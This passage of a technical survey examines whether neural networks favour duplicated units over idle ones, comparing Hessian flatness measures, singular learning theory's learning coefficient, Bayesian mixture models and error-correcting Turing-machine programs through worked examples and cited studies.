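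Martinelli and colleagues also found long channels running parallel to these lines, which training often entered. In a channel, two neurons have almost the same incoming weights, while their outgoing weights have opposite signs and keep growing. Compared with ordinary minima, the channels had a larger largest eigenvalue and a smallest eigenvalue closer to zero, so they were sharper in some directions and flatter in others. The difference between the paired neurons computes something that neither could compute alone, so they are not really duplicates.

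### Flatter networks with longer descriptions

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument links flatness to short descriptions, but copying can make a minimum flatter while making the network's description longer. In the depth-3 example, halving the trace allows the noise on each weight to be √2 times as large for the same loss, which saves half a bit per weight. But copying also increases the number of weights from 3 to 24. If each weight of the single path needed 10 bits, the description grows from 30 bits to 24 × 9.5 = 228 bits. A code that could describe repetition would avoid most of that increase, but the flat-minimum argument doesn't use one.

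This may be why the first algorithm designed to find flat minima removed spare units. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a forerunner of the 1997 paper, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained networks to minimise the error plus a term for the number of bits needed to describe the weights. One task was to decide from noisy examples whether a point's horizontal coordinate was positive. The flat-minimum search left one hidden unit active and reduced the output of the others to nearly zero, whereas ordinary training did not prune them.

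In a second task, a recurrent network had to remember an earlier input, which required only one hidden unit. Conventionally trained networks used both available units to store the input. In networks trained by flat-minimum search, strong inhibitory connections switched one unit off.

The algorithm favours this outcome because it measures flatness as the volume of a box around the solution, which is the product of how far each weight can move. Weights that have no effect can move a long way, so idle units make the box larger. Searching for flat minima by this measure produced something close to a minimal circuit. But the networks were tiny and trained with an explicit penalty, so the results are weak evidence of what ordinary training does in a large network.

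### Why a dormant backup need not flatten anything

The copies in the parallel-path network are all active. The Hessian doesn't register a fully dormant backup, because curvature concerns only small changes.

Two networks can be equally flat and still differ fourfold in their loss after a deletion. Suppose a main mechanism outputs m, which is 1 in the intact network, and a backup outputs ½ − m if m is below ½ and 0 otherwise. The target is 1 and the loss is again half the squared error. When m is near 1, the backup's output and its first and second derivatives are zero, so the Hessian has the same trace and largest eigenvalue as it would without the backup. Deleting the main mechanism sets m to 0, so the backup outputs ½ and the loss is ½ × (½)² = 0.125, compared with 0.5 without a backup.

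Flatness can decrease while resistance to deletion increases. In the parallel-path network at depth 1, going from one path to eight raises the trace from 1 to 8. But deleting a path raises the loss by 0.5 when there is only one, and by ½ × (1/8)² ≈ 0.008 when there are eight.

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are not dormant in this strict sense. When Gong and colleagues gradually reduced the name movers' output, the backups' response was almost proportional to the reduction. This suggests that the backups have no threshold and respond to smaller changes too.

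If so, the backups could flatten the loss in at least one direction. Removing the name movers lowered the margin between the two names by 0.28 when the backups could respond, and by 0.85 when the experimenters froze them. If the margin fell in a straight line as the name movers were turned down, the backups would make that line about a third as steep. The loss's curvature depends on the square of this steepness, so it would be about a ninth of its value with the backups frozen. This estimate applies only to the name movers' strength, which is one direction among millions.

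A more direct test would be to multiply the name movers' output by 1 − t and calculate the derivative of each backup's contribution at t = 0. Automatic differentiation gives this derivative without any finite change to the output. It would be zero for a backup that responds only past a threshold, and close to the backup's total gain after a full ablation if the response is graded. Comparing the second derivative of the loss with respect to t with the backups free to respond and with them frozen would show how much they flatten the loss in that direction.

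Some definitions of flatness go beyond curvature. In *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*, Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021) studied model networks in which every weight is +1 or −1, and counted how many other solutions lie at a given distance from a chosen one. They found dense regions of solutions extending over long distances around solutions that classify the training data by a wide margin. Such a count can include large changes to the weights, but it could still miss a backup, because a typical large change spreads over the whole network, whereas an ablation removes only one component.

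### Flatness as error-correcting redundancy

In evolutionary theory, a flat fitness peak means that an organism tolerates mutations. By analogy, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) proposed in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* that the flatness of a minimum reflects how redundantly the network recognises features of its input. If several pathways detect the same feature, a change that damages one of them matters less.

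They tested this on small image networks that classify handwritten digits, using three designs:

| Design | First-layer feature maps | Neurons in the hidden linear layer | Dropout | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Wide | 16 | 48 | 25% of units, 10% of inputs | 4 |
| Brittle Wide | 16 | 48 | none | 128 |
| Brittle Narrow | 4 | 12 | none | 128 |

To measure flatness, they moved each trained network's weights along at least five random directions, scaled layer by layer, and recorded how quickly the loss and accuracy worsened. The Robust Wide networks had flatter minima than the other two designs. The two wide designs have the same architecture, so width alone did not produce the difference.

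Kucharavy and colleagues initially trained the networks on eight of the ten digits. The flatter networks performed better when 10%, 25% or 50% of the input image and features were corrupted. But they did no better on the two digits left out of this training, and they did not learn those digits faster, beyond the head start that came from doing better on the familiar ones. The researchers concluded that flat minima are more robust but do not generalise better.

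The link to duplication is weaker than the link to robustness. Kucharavy and colleagues took resistance to corrupted inputs as a sign of redundant features, and did not identify or count duplicated mechanisms. The Robust Wide networks had also trained with 10% of their inputs missing, so they may have learned to tolerate corruption directly. Dropout and batch size changed together, so it is hard to attribute the result to either. Recognising digits that were absent from training is also an unusually hard test of generalisation, a term that more often means performance on new examples of familiar classes.

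Chen and colleagues offer a reason to expect flatness and resistance to input noise to go together even without duplicated mechanisms. The first layer multiplies the input by its weights, so a change in the input affects the next layer much as a change in those weights does. They used this to derive upper limits on how strongly the output can react to changes in the input, and these limits tighten as the minimum becomes flatter. The limits also depend on the size of the weights and inputs, so flatness alone doesn't determine the sensitivity.

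### Rescaling and the search for a better measure

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that common measures of flatness can change while the network's function stays the same. The argument uses rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the change.

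A single path with two weights, both equal to 1, has a Hessian trace of 1² + 1² = 2. Changing the weights to 10 and 0.1 leaves the slope at 1 but raises the trace to 100.01. Dinh and colleagues proved that, in rectified networks with one hidden layer, this rescaling can make the largest Hessian eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is non-zero. They also proved that the volume of the surrounding low-loss region is infinite for every minimum whose two layers both have non-zero weights, so measuring that volume doesn't help either.

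Rescaling matters for copies because a path can be copied in more than one way. Splitting the two-weight path into eight clones, each with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1/8, raises the trace from 2 to 8 + 1/8 = 8.125. Rescaling every clone so that its two weights are equal brings the trace back to 2. A comparison of traces could therefore make the same eight copies look harmful or harmless, depending on how their weights are scaled.

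Dinh and colleagues proved that sharp networks with good predictions exist, but not that training finds them. Researchers have nevertheless looked for measures that rescaling can't change. One is adaptive sharpness, which scales each weight's disturbance to the weight's size. Another is relative flatness, which multiplies curvature by the size of the weights. For a network with one output, relative flatness is the squared norm of the last layer's weights times the trace of the Hessian with respect to those weights.

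Copying lowers adaptive sharpness under random disturbances but leaves relative flatness unchanged. With random disturbances, adaptive sharpness corresponds to the proportional noise considered earlier, under which the output variance falls as 1/k. For relative flatness, the last layer of the parallel-path network has a squared norm of k^(1 − 2/L) and a Hessian trace of k^(2/L − 1), and their product is 1 for every k and L. Removing the dependence on scale therefore doesn't settle whether copies flatten the loss.

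Practical versions of these measures can also bring the problem back. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines an easily computed upper bound that recent work has used in place of relative flatness. In a classifier with a softmax output, which converts scores into probabilities, adding the same vector to every class's weights changes neither the predictions nor the exact measure, but it can make the upper bound grow without limit. Even the standard convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the bound on average, compared with centring the weights on their mean. Centring the weights first removes the problem. Researchers had used the uncentred bound as a training penalty to test whether flatness causes generalisation, and Opazo found that this penalty could push two networks with identical predictions towards different predictions.

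### Flatness as a predictor of generalisation

The robustness thesis doesn't depend on flatness predicting generalisation, since training could favour flat minima even if they performed no better on new data. But people sometimes infer that trained networks must be flat from the fact that they generalise well, and that inference does depend on a reliable link between flatness and generalisation.

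There is evidence for a link between flatness and generalisation. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) reviews theoretical limits on test error based on flatness, and training methods that seek flat minima and reach good solutions, including some that use no gradients. But the link has exceptions even in simple models. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found that flatness provably implies generalisation in some two-layer networks. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, though algorithms that minimise sharpness still find good solutions in some of those cases.

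Adaptive sharpness did not restore a general rule that flatter models generalise better. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested it on image and language models and found that it correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. In several cases, sharper models did better on data unlike their training data.

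Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found a similar reversal when they changed the training method. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs ten times for each method, with matching starting weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lowers the loss at the nearby weights where it is highest, and augmentation adds altered versions of the training images. Relative flatness, despite its name, is higher for sharper minima.

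| Training method | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The best networks were by far the sharpest, but part of this contrast may come from the loss function. Chen and colleagues warn that under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a network with large weights and a very low loss can look flat without generalising well. The baseline network fitted its training data more closely than the one with augmentation and SAM, classifying essentially all the images correctly rather than about 98%. The network with SAM alone also classified essentially all of them correctly, so the loss function is less likely to explain its smaller difference from the baseline. Among networks trained without regularisation, Mason-Williams and colleagues did find a strong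 correlation between flatness and a small gap between training and test accuracy.

The amount of training data can also reverse the relationship. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured how far they could move a network's weights in 500 random directions before the loss crossed a threshold. Networks trained on all the MNIST digits also fit a 1% subset, but their minima in that subset's loss were much sharper than those of networks trained on the subset alone. The networks trained on all the digits still generalised far better. When Fan and colleagues held the data fixed and varied only the batch size, flatter minima went with higher test accuracy.

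Comparisons at equal loss are the most relevant to the question of an effective prior, which concerns networks that fit the data equally well. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) made this comparison for language models fine-tuned on particular tasks, measuring flatness by the Fisher trace, a curvature estimate based on squared gradients. The trace fell as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rose, as theories of SGD's bias towards flat minima predict. But among runs with matched loss, the trace did not reliably rank models by quality, and a lower trace was sometimes associated with higher quality and sometimes with lower.

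## Parameter degeneracy: a copied unit compared with an idle one

Curvature can't distinguish a direction in which the loss never changes from one in which it rises only at fourth order, because the second derivative is zero along both. Singular learning theory can, so it can be used to compare a spare unit that copies a working unit with one that sits idle. In some small networks, an ideal Bayesian learner prefers the copy, whereas a minimal-circuit prior would favor the idle unit. The learner's preference depends on how many weights each unit has, how many spare units there are, and how easily a unit can stay idle with the given activation function.

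### The volume law and the posterior

Take a weight setting that fits the target exactly, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. If the loss is analytic (equal to its Taylor series near each point), Watanabe's theory gives, for small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and λ, the exponent of ε, is the learning coefficient. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* defines the local learning coefficient as this exponent. The lower λ is, the more slowly the volume shrinks as ε falls. With m = 1, reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 reduces the volume by a factor of 1,000,000 when λ = 3/2 but only 100,000 when λ = 5/4.

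The same exponent determines how much posterior probability collects around the solution. Suppose the loss is the average negative log-likelihood per example. After n examples, a weight setting with excess loss ε has about e^(−nε) times the likelihood of the best setting. If the prior is roughly uniform near the solution and m = 1, adding up the likelihood over all levels of loss gives

posterior mass ∝ ∫ e^(−nε) dV(ε) ≈ cλ ∫ e^(−nε) ε^(λ−1) dε = c Γ(λ + 1) n^(−λ)

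The factor Γ(λ + 1) does not depend on n, while the factor (log n)^(m−1) grows with m. Weights with an excess loss far above 1/n contribute almost nothing, so the mass is roughly the volume V(1/n).

Taking minus the logarithm of this mass, and including the loss L at the solution itself, gives the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

The posterior puts more mass on solutions with lower free energy. When two solutions fit equally well, nL is the same for both, so the one with the lower λ gets more mass once n is large enough.

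In a regular model, each of the d parameters affects the loss at second order. The weights with excess loss below ε then form an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. If the loss rises more slowly in some directions, λ is lower. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each direction, a direction contributes 1/2 to λ if the loss rises as the second power of distance along it, 1/4 if it rises as the fourth power, and 0 if it never changes.

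*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that most machine learning models are not regular. A simple example is a network that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, when the right output is always zero. The loss is proportional to a²b², so the low-loss region, where |ab| < √ε, is shaped like a cross. For weights between −1 and 1, its area is 4√ε × (1 + log(1/√ε)). This gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas a regular model with two parameters has λ = 1.

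The reduction in λ can be much larger. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, cites the exact result for a linear network with d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs whose target is zero. The network has 2d² weights, but λ is 3d²/8 when d is even. For d = 10, λ is 37.5, compared with 100 for a regular model with the same 200 weights.

λ also differs from the flatness measures based on the Hessian. It doesn't depend on how large the non-zero curvatures are, since those affect only the constant c. Rescaling the weights along a path, which can make the Hessian trace arbitrarily large, leaves λ unchanged. In the parallel-path linear network, λ is 1/2 however the paths share the work, because the loss depends only on the total slope. A copied path and an idle one therefore tie. The two measures also differ in the other direction, because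 λ depends on fourth-order and higher terms that the Hessian omits.

### Two tanh units

Tanh is a smooth, S-shaped activation function that passes through zero. Suppose the target is A tanh(Bx), with A and B both non-zero, and the network has two units without biases (constants added to a unit's input):

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x)

One unit would be enough. Let the loss be the squared error averaged over a continuous range of inputs.

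Suppose first that the second unit is idle because its outgoing weight a₂ is zero, while b₂ has some non-zero value other than ±B. Near this solution,

error ≈ (a₁ − A) tanh(Bx) + A(b₁ − B) x sech²(Bx) + a₂ tanh(b₂x)

These three functions of x are linearly independent, so their contributions can't cancel. The loss therefore rises at second order in three directions. The fourth weight, b₂, has no effect while a₂ is zero. So λ = 3 × 1/2 = 3/2.

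Now suppose the second unit is a copy: both incoming weights equal B, and the two outgoing weights are non-zero and add up to A. Move the incoming weights to b₁ = B + u and b₂ = B + v. Then

error ≈ (a₁ + a₂ − A) tanh(Bx) + (a₁u + a₂v) x sech²(Bx) + ½(a₁u² + a₂v²) x² tanh″(Bx)

The first two coefficients must be close to zero, and each contributes 1/2 to λ. When both are exactly zero, a little algebra gives

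a₁u² + a₂v² = (a₁a₂/A)(u − v)²

Pulling the two incoming weights apart thus produces an error proportional to the square of the gap and a loss proportional to its fourth power, so this direction contributes 1/4 to λ. The last direction transfers outgoing weight from one copy to the other, which changes nothing, so it contributes 0. Therefore λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4.

| Second unit | Second-order directions | Fourth-order directions | Flat directions | λ |
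|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle (a₂ = 0) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Copy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5/4 |

Kurumadani's formula gives the same two values. In general, the formula gives only an upper bound on the learning coefficient, but for tanh networks with one input, the lower value matches the exact coefficient that Miki Aoyagi derived earlier.

The posterior mass around the copies is about n^(3/2) ÷ n^(5/4) = n^(1/4) times the mass around the idle solutions. With 1,000,000 examples, that ratio is about 32 to 1, ignoring constants.

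The constants and a logarithmic factor could both matter at this scale. If the idle unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both near zero, the loss depends on their product, as in the cross-shaped region above. Then m = 2, which multiplies the idle side by log n, or about 14. The ratio n^(1/4)/log n is about 2.3, so the copy's advantage becomes decisive only with far more data.

Small differences in fit can also outweigh the difference in λ. At n = 1,000,000, the copy's lower λ reduces the free energy by ¼ log n ≈ 3.5. An idle solution would cancel this if its loss were 3.5 millionths lower per example. Likewise, if a real backup mechanism improves predictions even slightly, the better fit probably raises its posterior probability more than degeneracy does.

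The Hessian trace can rank the two solutions differently from λ. Let T be the average of tanh²(Bx) and S the average of x² sech⁴(Bx). Up to a common factor, the trace is 2T + A²S/2 for two equal copies and T + A²S for a working unit beside an idle one with both weights at zero. The copies are therefore flatter by this measure only if A²S > 2T, whereas λ favours the copies whatever the value of A.

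### More weights per unit and more spares

The copy has an advantage only when each unit has one input and no bias. With N inputs, the incoming weights of two copies can separate in N directions, each contributing 1/4. An idle unit contributes only 1/2 however many inputs it has, because setting its single outgoing weight to zero is enough. The copy therefore contributes less than the idle unit with one input, the same with two, and more with three or more. A bias acts as another incoming weight, so giving each of the two original tanh units a bias makes the contributions equal.

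Extra outputs complicate this comparison. A unit with N incoming weights, M outgoing weights and no bias is idle if its incoming weights or its outgoing weights are all zero, so an idle unit adds the smaller of N/2 and M/2. For a copy, let d be the difference between the two units' incoming weights, with N entries, and let e be the part of the copy's outgoing weights that is not proportional to the original unit's, with M − 1 entries. The remaining errors are about |e||d| and |d|² in size. The volume in which both stay below √ε shrinks as ε^((N+M−1)/4) if N is at least M, and as ε^(N/2), up to a logarithm, if N is smaller.

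The copied unit has a lower λ than the idle one only if N = M, and then by just 1/4. The two exponents are equal if N < M or N = M + 1, and the idle unit has the lower λ if N > M + 1.

The number of spares matters too. Kurumadani compared two arrangements: every spare has both its weights at zero, or every spare has the same incoming weight as one working unit. For tanh with one input and one output, the formulas give these additions to λ:

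| Spare units | All parked at zero | All copying one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 2.17 |

Copying is favoured with up to eight spare units, the two options tie at nine, and setting the spares to zero is favoured from ten onwards. With 16 spares and 1,000,000 examples, setting them to zero is favoured by about 10 to 1, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

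Kurumadani explains the formula as a shopping problem. Each spare unit adds one to a budget, the items have fixed prices, and λ increases by half the number of items the budget buys, with fractions allowed. The prices are the orders at which errors appear. For spares parked near zero, the prices are 1, 3, 5, 7, ..., because the Taylor series of tanh has only odd powers. For copies near a working unit, they are 2, 3, 4, 5, ..., because the working unit can absorb the first-order error. The first item is more expensive for copies, so a small budget buys fewer items and λ stays lower. But prices rise faster near zero, and by the tenth spare the same budget buys fewer items for parked units than for copies.

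The crossover depends on the activation function. For swish, a smooth function close to ReLU, copying and idling tie at 17 spare units when there is one output. For e^x − 1, copying is never worse than leaving the spare units idle at zero.

### ReLU units can idle at no cost

A ReLU unit can be off for every input. For example, suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a unit computes max(0, wx − b) with b greater than |w|. Its output is zero on every input and stays zero when w, b or the outgoing weight changes slightly. All three directions are flat, so the unit adds nothing to λ. Bushnaq is right that an unused neuron still constrains its weights, but the only penalty is the prior probability that the weights lie in the off region, which doesn't shrink as n grows.

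A copied unit can't have a lower λ than an idle one. Take the target A max(0, x − t), which is zero up to a kink at t and then rises with slope A. A single unit must match both the slope and the kink, so λ = 1. With two copies, the total slope and the weighted average of the two kinks must match the target, which again contributes 1. If the kinks are a distance s apart, there is also an error of size about s over an interval of width s. The squared error is then proportional to s³, which adds 1/3, for a total of λ = 4/3.

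λ is 4/3 when the spare unit copies the first and 1 when it is idle. Ignoring constants, the posterior odds for an idle unit over a copy are n^(1/3), or 100 to 1 at n = 1,000,000 examples. No other use of the spare unit near this solution could bring λ below 1, because the first unit's slope and kink must still match the part of the function that the spare doesn't supply.

### Embedding a small network in a wider one

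Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, studied how a wide network can compute exactly the same function as a narrow one. They describe three ways to use the surplus units:

- In unit replication, the surplus units have the same incoming weights as an existing unit and share its outgoing weights.
- Inactive units have incoming weights that make their output zero, and their outgoing weights are free.
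- In inactive propagation, the outgoing weights are zero and the incoming weights are free.

Héctor Sussmann had earlier proved that, for tanh networks with one hidden layer, these three methods are essentially the only ways to add a unit without changing the function. Such a unit is therefore either a copy or idle, apart from mixtures of the three.

Fukumizu and colleagues then asked whether a minimum of the narrow network is still a minimum in the wider one. If each copy takes a fixed share of the original unit's outgoing weights, the gradient is always zero at the new point, but the point may be a saddle. Whether it is a saddle depends on a matrix G, the sum over training examples of the second derivatives of the unit's output, each weighted by how the loss responds to that output.

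For smooth networks with one output and positive shares, the copies form a minimum if G and the narrow network's Hessian are both positive definite (all their eigenvalues are positive). They form a saddle if G is negative definite or has eigenvalues of both signs. With two or more outputs, even a definite G gives a saddle unless F, a related matrix built from first derivatives, is zero. Copying a ReLU unit also gives a saddle when F is non-zero, provided no training input lies exactly at the unit's kink. Adding ReLU units that are off for every training input always preserves the minimum.

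None of these points can be a saddle when the training error is zero, because the loss can't fall any further. Training is therefore most likely to make exact copies differ while the network still makes errors, when doing so can lower the loss.

At zero training error, the Hessian also shows that the copy is more degenerate than the idle unit, as in the tanh calculation. For smooth networks, an idle unit gives a block of non-zero curvature. Fukumizu and colleagues list a non-zero block for copies as well, but their formula weights each example by the derivative of its loss. Those derivatives are all zero when every example fits exactly, so the copies' block vanishes. Counting only second-order directions would put λ at 1 for the copy and 3/2 for the idle unit, which would exaggerate the copy's advantage as n^(1/2) instead of n^(1/4).

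For ReLU networks fitted to a finite training set, the surplus block is zero for both copies and units that are off. If no training example lies at the kink, a small gap between the copies' kinks changes no training output, so the copy is only as degenerate as the idle unit. When inputs fill the gap, the loss rises with the cube of the gap's width.

Fukumizu and colleagues also used PAC-Bayes bounds to connect flat directions to generalisation. These bounds put an upper limit on the expected error on new data when weights are drawn from a distribution Q. The limit is the training error plus a term that grows with the divergence of Q from a prior P chosen before seeing the data. Where the loss is flat, Q can be as broad as P, which keeps the divergence small.

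They compared smooth and ReLU networks with the same number of inactive surplus units. The smooth network's bound had an extra term that grows with the number of surplus weights, because its idle units must keep their incoming weights close to particular values, while a ReLU unit can stay off over a whole region of weight values. This difference also makes an idle tanh unit add 1/2 to λ and an idle ReLU unit add 0, but the comparison is between activation functions, not between copied and idle units.

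In a small experiment, they trained networks with five hidden units to fit ten points exactly, added idle units, and then added random noise to all the weights. Over 1,000 trials, error on new data rose with the number of added units for tanh networks but not for ReLU networks. They also noted that a penalty on weight size would favour idle units with all their weights at zero over copies, even in networks where λ favours the copies.

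### Emptying and merging in mixture models

Statisticians have proved a close parallel for mixture models, which describe data as coming from several overlapping groups, called components. Each component has a weight p, its share of the data, and d parameters of its own, such as a mean. In a model with more components than the data need, a surplus component can have zero weight, like an idle unit, or be identical to a real one, like a copied unit.

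Rousseau and Mengersen (2011), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, proved that the prior on the weights affects whether the posterior empties surplus components or merges them with real ones. They used priors such as the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) when a weight p is near zero. The prior is uniform when α = 1, and a smaller α puts more prior probability near zero. As the data accumulate, the posterior empties the surplus components if every component's α is below d/2, and merges them with real ones if every α is above d/2.

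The threshold follows from comparing two prior probabilities. An emptied component must have a weight below about n^(−1/2), which has prior probability proportional to n^(−α/2). A merged component can keep a substantial weight, but its d parameters must lie within about n^(−1/4) of the real component's, which has prior probability proportional to n^(−d/4). Each surplus component therefore adds α/2 to the exponent if emptied and d/4 if merged.

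| Parameters per component (α = 1) | Added if emptied | Added if merged | Posterior's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Merge |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Not settled by the theorem |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | Empty |

With α = 1, these numbers match those for a tanh unit with d inputs and one output. Rousseau and Mengersen also fitted two-component models to simulated data from a single normal distribution. With d = 1, the component weights stayed unstable while the components' parameters moved closer together, and with d = 3, one component was effectively empty.

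The parallel shows that degeneracy favours copies only where leaving a unit idle carries a large penalty. Lowering α reduces the penalty for an empty component and leaves the penalty for merging unchanged, so the same model can switch from merging surplus components to emptying them. In the tanh example, a prior on the outgoing weight with density proportional to |a|^(α−1) near zero would have the same effect, favouring the idle unit over the copy for any α below 1/2. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (van Havre, White and colleagues, 2015) uses this switch in a sampling algorithm that runs many versions of a model in parallel. Their α values range from 30, which forces surplus components to merge, down to almost zero, which empties them.

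The threshold at d/2 is still the accepted result, and *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning* (Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone, 2026) starts from it to choose α from the data. But an emptied component need not disappear completely. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) showed that under several common priors the posterior can fail to converge to the true number of clusters, even though the surplus weights can vanish under suitable conditions. By analogy, counting every unit with a non-zero outgoing weight could overstate how many units a network uses.

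### Estimating λ in real networks

Exact values of λ are known only for special cases such as linear networks and some small non-linear ones. For larger networks, researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the trained solution. The standard estimator, which Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, follows from the volume law. If weights with excess loss ε are sampled in proportion to e^(−nβε), then their average excess loss is λ/(nβ). Rearranging gives

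estimated λ = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at the trained weights)

The usual choice is β = 1/log n. The sampling method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes gradient steps with added random noise. An extra term pulls the weights back towards the trained solution to keep them from moving to another one.

The copy and the idle tanh unit differ in λ by only 1/4, which is hard to measure this way. With 1,000,000 examples, nβ is about 72,000, so the average excess loss would be about 0.0000173 for λ = 5/4 and 0.0000207 for λ = 3/2. The sampler would have to detect a difference of about 0.0000035. In a large network, 1/4 would also be a tiny part of the total λ.

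The sampler also has practical weaknesses. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* notes that SGLD needs many passes through the data to settle, and calls the term that holds the weights in place ad hoc. It proposes estimating the local volume directly, which takes fewer samples and works for networks far from a minimum. A volume estimate also includes the constant c, which can matter as much as λ at realistic values of n.

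Estimates of λ have nonetheless been useful for tracking larger changes. According to Kurumadani, Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate while training transformers and found that its changes marked stages of development, many of which coincided with changes in the networks' internal structure and behaviour. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used a refined version to study how attention heads specialise. Neither result requires the estimate to be accurate to within 1/4, but comparing a single copied unit with an idle one would. Kurumadani argues that exact values are useful for checking such estimates. The two-unit tanh network would be a demanding test, since its λ is known to be 5/4 around the copies and 3/2 around the idle solutions.

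## Error correction inside a computation, and what copies cost there

In the two-unit tanh network, a copy lowers λ because the two units can diverge with little effect on the loss. Copies might also lower λ by correcting each other's errors. Murfet argues in *Simple versus Short* (2024) that Bayesian learners prefer run-time error correction. The argument holds for a certain class of programs, but it favours efficient correction over plain duplication. Three copies of a program with a majority vote have a higher λ than one copy beside unused space.

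### Programs with misread instructions

Murfet considers a learner that infers a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Each program is a Turing machine, defined by a table of instructions. A universal Turing machine runs it by reading the table from a description tape and carrying out the instructions on a work tape.

Ordinary programs are isolated points, but λ measures volume and so requires a continuous space. Murfet constructs one by letting the universal machine misread each symbol on the description tape with some probability. These probabilities are the parameters, and an ordinary program is the corner of the space where they are all zero. Errors are independent between readings, so the machine may read a symbol correctly at one step and misread it at the next.

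Take one symbol with misreading probability w, which the machine reads l times. A particular pattern with b misreadings has probability

w^b × (1 − w)^(l−b)

If one misreading can spoil the output, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to w when w is small. If the program gives the right answer despite any s misreadings, a wrong answer requires at least s + 1 misreadings, so its probability is at most of order w^(s+1).

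The loss is proportional to the square of that probability, because the model also includes a small fixed chance of error in every observed output. (Without it, the loss would be proportional to the probability itself, and every λ in this section would double, leaving their ranking unchanged.) An ordinary symbol has a loss of order w² and adds 1/2 to λ. Murfet proved that a symbol with s corrected misreadings has a loss of order w^(s+2) or higher, so it adds at most 1/(s + 2). Squaring w^(s+1) gives a tighter bound of 1/(2(s + 1)). For one corrected misreading, the two bounds are 1/3 and 1/4.

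Murfet concluded that when two codes have the same length and fit the data equally well, the posterior can give more weight to one because it corrects errors and the other does not. Description length would rank the two equally. But the comparison holds length fixed, so it doesn't show whether the posterior would favor a longer program that includes spare copies.

### A bound for programs that correct several errors

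Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, extended the argument to many symbols at once. Let d be the number of possible misreadings, each with its own probability. A symbol that the machine could mistake for any of three others counts three times. If the program gives the right output on every input despite any combination of up to C misreadings, then

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

A volume argument shows why. Let S be the sum of the d probabilities. A wrong output needs at least C + 1 misreadings, so its probability is at most a constant times S^(C+1), and the loss is at most a constant times S^(2(C+1)). Every setting with S below about ε^(1/(2(C+1))) therefore has a loss below ε. In d dimensions, these settings fill a volume proportional to ε^(d/(2(C+1))). The low-loss region is at least this large, so λ is at most d/(2(C+1)).

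No program can meet the condition for every possible misreading, because no later step can repair the answer if the machine misreads the instruction that sets its final state. Murfet and Troiani therefore choose a set of allowed errors and fix all other misreading probabilities at zero, so d and λ refer only to the allowed errors. For a program that runs several times and takes a majority vote, this means assuming that the voting instructions are never misread, so the theorem measures the benefit of error correction without fully accounting for the mechanism that provides it.

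Murfet and Troiani's worked example is a machine called detectA, which decides whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Its table has six rows, one for each combination of three symbols and two states (accept and reject). Each row gives a symbol to write, a state to enter and a direction to move. The machine can misread these entries in 30 ways. They ran it for two steps on the six strings of length one or two.

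On these inputs, 24 of the 30 misreadings never make the answer wrong on their own, so the corresponding directions don't matter to second order. With C = 1 and only those errors allowed, λ is at most 24/4 = 6, compared with 12 if each added 1/2. Some pairs of errors do make the answer wrong. For example, on input A, the machine may write a B by mistake, then misread the row for B in the accept state and switch to reject.

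The six remaining misreadings affect the output in only four independent ways, so the Hessian has rank 4. This leaves two flat directions, but they lead out of the space of noisy programs because they require a negative misreading probability. All six probabilities must therefore stay below about √ε, which contributes 3 to λ. The other 24 misreadings contribute at most 6, so λ for the whole machine is between 3 and 9. It would be 15 if every misreading spoiled the output.

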